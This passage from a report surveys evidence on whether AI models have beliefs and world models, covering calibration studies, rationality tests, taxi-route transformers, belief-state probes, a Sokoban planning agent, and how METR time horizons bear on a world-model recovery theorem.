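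For highly capable models, the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the remaining answers and ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the best models, they stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the method to two settings and applied it to the third. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

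This is good evidence that strong models have as-if beliefs about such questions. The experiment also partly avoids the problem that made the walker's credence ambiguous, because the instructions often state the payoffs, so the observer doesn't have to guess them. But the scale of the hidden number still depends on the assumption that the model's stated probabilities scatter around it. Weaker models sometimes gave answers that seemed to reflect one underlying number on a different scale for each type of question, much like Zynda's transformed credences. Because each case has only one yes-or-no unknown, the experiment can't establish that a model's beliefs about different events fit together.

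Smolin and Wilder also let a model reason for a while and then measured its belief several times from the same point. Its beliefs shifted substantially as it reasoned. We may therefore have to attribute a belief to a model at a particular stage of a particular conversation. This fits the finding that forecasts are coherent within a session but not across sessions.

Other studies also find that recent models do better than Pal and colleagues' results suggest, though with limits. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models choose which experiments to run next, and the beliefs they express in their reasoning correlate well with their choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models can update their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires but get worse at it as an interaction goes on.

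### Tests of economic rationality

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to test preferences as well as beliefs. It divided economic rationality into many separate elements, scored 14 language models on them and combined the scores into a "report card". The card shows which kinds of decision a model handles badly, but it doesn't measure how far the model is from the nearest expected utility maximiser, so we can't use it in an error bound.

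In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews summarises later tests of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The tests found widespread violations, but models that did more reasoning before answering obeyed the axioms substantially better. We would expect this if some of the incoherence comes from too little computation.

Preferences among plain outcomes look more orderly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility ranking to each of seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, in areas such as countries and policies. The rankings predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so an observer who used the fitted utilities to infer beliefs from a model's behaviour could be badly mistaken. Pairwise choices between outcomes also do not by themselves reveal probabilities. *A Survey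 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that results in this area vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, and warns against treating them as evidence of a stable utility function.

### Good routes from a wrong map

The selection theorems start from performance instead of consistency, and some well-known experiments seem to contradict them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each network had to produce a legal route, turn by turn, from a given start to a given destination. A network trained on shortest routes succeeded 99% of the time, yet its implied map of the city was incoherent.

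One measure uses pairs of partial routes that end in different places, so some continuations are legal after one route but not the other. A network with the right map should give such a continuation a reasonable probability after the route where it is legal and almost none after the other.

Vafa and colleagues also forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. The table shows how often a network still completed its route.

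| Network learned from | Replacement turn | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes | the network's least likely legal turn | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | random | 99% or more | 99% or more | 99% or more | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks | the network's least likely legal turn | 99% or more | 99% or more | 99% or more | 93% | 51% |

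A network with the true map would complete every route in the table.

These results don't contradict the recovery theorem, because the taxi networks don't meet its conditions. In a city with fixed streets, every transition has probability 0 or 1, so the theorem's error bound is zero for any failure rate below 1. An agent that met the conditions would have to encode the street map exactly, even if it usually failed at its goals. But the conditions cover every composite goal up to some depth, from every position. The taxi networks accept only one kind of goal, and the network trained on shortest routes fails at almost all of those goals after a few detours. Its 99% success rate applies only to the positions that its own routes reach.

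The networks that learned from random walks support this reading. Their training took them to unusual positions, and they coped with far more detours. The networks with wider experience had better maps, as we would expect from the theorems, though this comparison doesn't prove that narrow training causes every gap in a map.

Some detour failures may come from a poor estimate of the taxi's position rather than a faulty map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar test on 10,000 rides, in which three-quarters of the moves were the ones the network rated least likely among the legal moves that kept the goal within reach. The network stopped at the goal on 64% of rides, made an illegal move on 26% and stopped in the wrong place on 11%. Failures were associated with a weak internal signal of the taxi's position, and editing that signal let the network recover. So at least some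 of the time, the network had an adequate map but no reliable estimate of the taxi's position, which in this report's terms is a failure of its belief state and not its world model.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of planets, and it predicted the orbits well. They then gave it a small amount of data on a new task, predicting the forces on the planets. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples, but when this one extrapolated from them, its predictions didn't follow Newton's laws.

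A model can predict a planet's next position from its past positions, without using forces. Similarly, when Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained networks on the board game Othello, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same legal next moves. Two such boards will eventually call for different predictions, but a transformer can process all the earlier moves again each time it makes a prediction, so it doesn't need to distinguish the boards until then. The results about what an agent must remember apply to agents that rely on memory alone, so they don't cover a transformer with access to the whole game.

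The paper also reports that networks whose extrapolations more closely fitted the true world model performed better on new tasks that depended on that model. This agrees with the general pattern of the theorems, in which a wider range of tasks requires a more accurate model.

### Beliefs and plans inside networks

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states directly. They trained small transformers to predict sequences of symbols from a source with hidden states. When there are three hidden states, each belief state is a set of three probabilities and can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For the source they studied most closely, these points form a fractal. They found a linear projection of the network's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, that reproduced this fractal.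 Networks that reproduced it more accurately also made better predictions.

Nobody had trained those networks to represent probabilities of hidden states. But the networks were small and had no other training data, so it was unclear whether a general language model would also represent such probabilities.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that when the language model Qwen3.5-9B received sequences from 40 such sources in its prompts, a linear probe could read the belief states from its internal activity. Yet the model's predictions matched those of a simpler observer that uses less of the sequence. The paper concludes that the model's outputs reflect its internal information only imperfectly. Someone who studied only those outputs would therefore underestimate what the model represents. If a state counts as a belief only to the extent that it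 guides behaviour, the model's belief state is at best partly a belief.

Probes can also mislead, so these experiments need controls. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a network on natural-looking documents in which a hidden variable moved around a ring of eight states. A probe recovered a noisy version of the ideal observer's probabilities. But a probe could also guess the current state better than chance in a network that was never trained on these documents, because ordinary text contains traces of the same features. In another network, trained on documents where the eight states appeared as often but were not arranged in a ring, a probe could estimate the state fairly well after enough text from a single state. The first network has to be compared with these two to tell how much it had learned about how the hidden variable moves.

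Experiments that change an agent's internal state give stronger evidence of belief. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the next state. Bush and colleagues used probes to find features relevant to planning and watched plans form inside the agent. When they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The agent also played better when it had extra time to compute before moving, as a planner should, and its method resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

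This agent passes a version of the test that the commuter's lookup table fails. It shows that training can produce something that works like a model even when the designers don't build one in. However, Bush and colleagues altered a plan, not an estimate of how likely each next state is, and the agent plays only one game.

A network might also model only the part of its environment that bears on what it can do. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal et al., 2026) treats language models as partial world models of this kind, with the aim of making an agent's search for good actions more efficient. An affordance is an action that a situation makes possible, such as pulling a handle. An agent with a partial model would be reliable about the transitions it uses and might encode nothing sensible about the rest.

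### Why nobody can simply look up δ and n

To apply the recovery theorem to a deployed agent, we would need its failure rate δ on goals of depth n. The best-known figures on how well agents do on longer tasks come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each AI agent that gives its probability of success at each task length. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which this probability is 50%. METR (2026) estimates that the time horizon of frontier agents has doubled every 89 days since 2024.

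The falling curve shows that real agents fail more often on longer tasks, so no single δ describes them at every depth. But the theorem uses a different scale from either of METR's.

METR measures how often an agent succeeds, whereas δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. The two agree if the best policy would always succeed, which may be nearly true of a well-specified programming task. They differ when luck matters. If no policy could achieve a goal more than half the time, an agent that succeeds half the time has a failure rate δ of zero.

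A success rate of 50% can also arise in different ways. If the best policy always succeeds, an agent that completes every task half the time has a failure rate of 0.5 on each, which is low enough for the original theorem if the agent is deterministic. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the guarantee Cifuentes proved for agents that randomise ends at exactly 0.5. An agent that always completes one half of the tasks and never completes the other half has a failure rate of 1 on the tasks it fails, so no worst-case theorem applies to it.

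The other scale, human working time, can't stand in for the number of sub-goals. Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours, its success falls exponentially with the length of the task, and the best policy always succeeds. If a sub-goal takes a human one minute, the agent's chance of success halves every 240 sub-goals. The earlier formula for such an agent then guarantees that an observer can estimate any transition probability near 0.5 to within about 0.06. If a sub-goal takes ten minutes, the same agent's chance of success halves every 24 sub-goals, and the guarantee weakens to 0.20. Both figures assume that the decay is no worse on the agent's weakest goals than on the average task.

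The time a task takes people isn't an even scale of difficulty for AI agents either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily more difficult outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

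The horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% no matter how he accounted for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

The theorems also require competence at a very broad set of goals, but current agents' competence is uneven. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker on work that called for judgment. When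 METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in those companies' everyday work than benchmarks suggest.

For open-ended work, more data would not be enough to measure δ, the agent's shortfall from the best possible policy, because nobody knows how often that policy would produce a useful evaluation. The theorems also assume that the observer can give the agent one goal after another and compare its choices. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that an agent that sees only its own history has no goal input for the observer to vary, and any model it has must be in its memory.

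A simulated environment would remove several of these obstacles. A researcher who sets the transition probabilities can calculate the best policy, count the sub-goals and pose the theorem's bets to a language model in words. Richens and colleagues posed the bets to much simpler agents in their own notation. The researcher could then measure δ for a specific n, but the result would apply only to that simulation. The taxi networks show that a 99% success rate can fall sharply just a few turns away from familiar streets.
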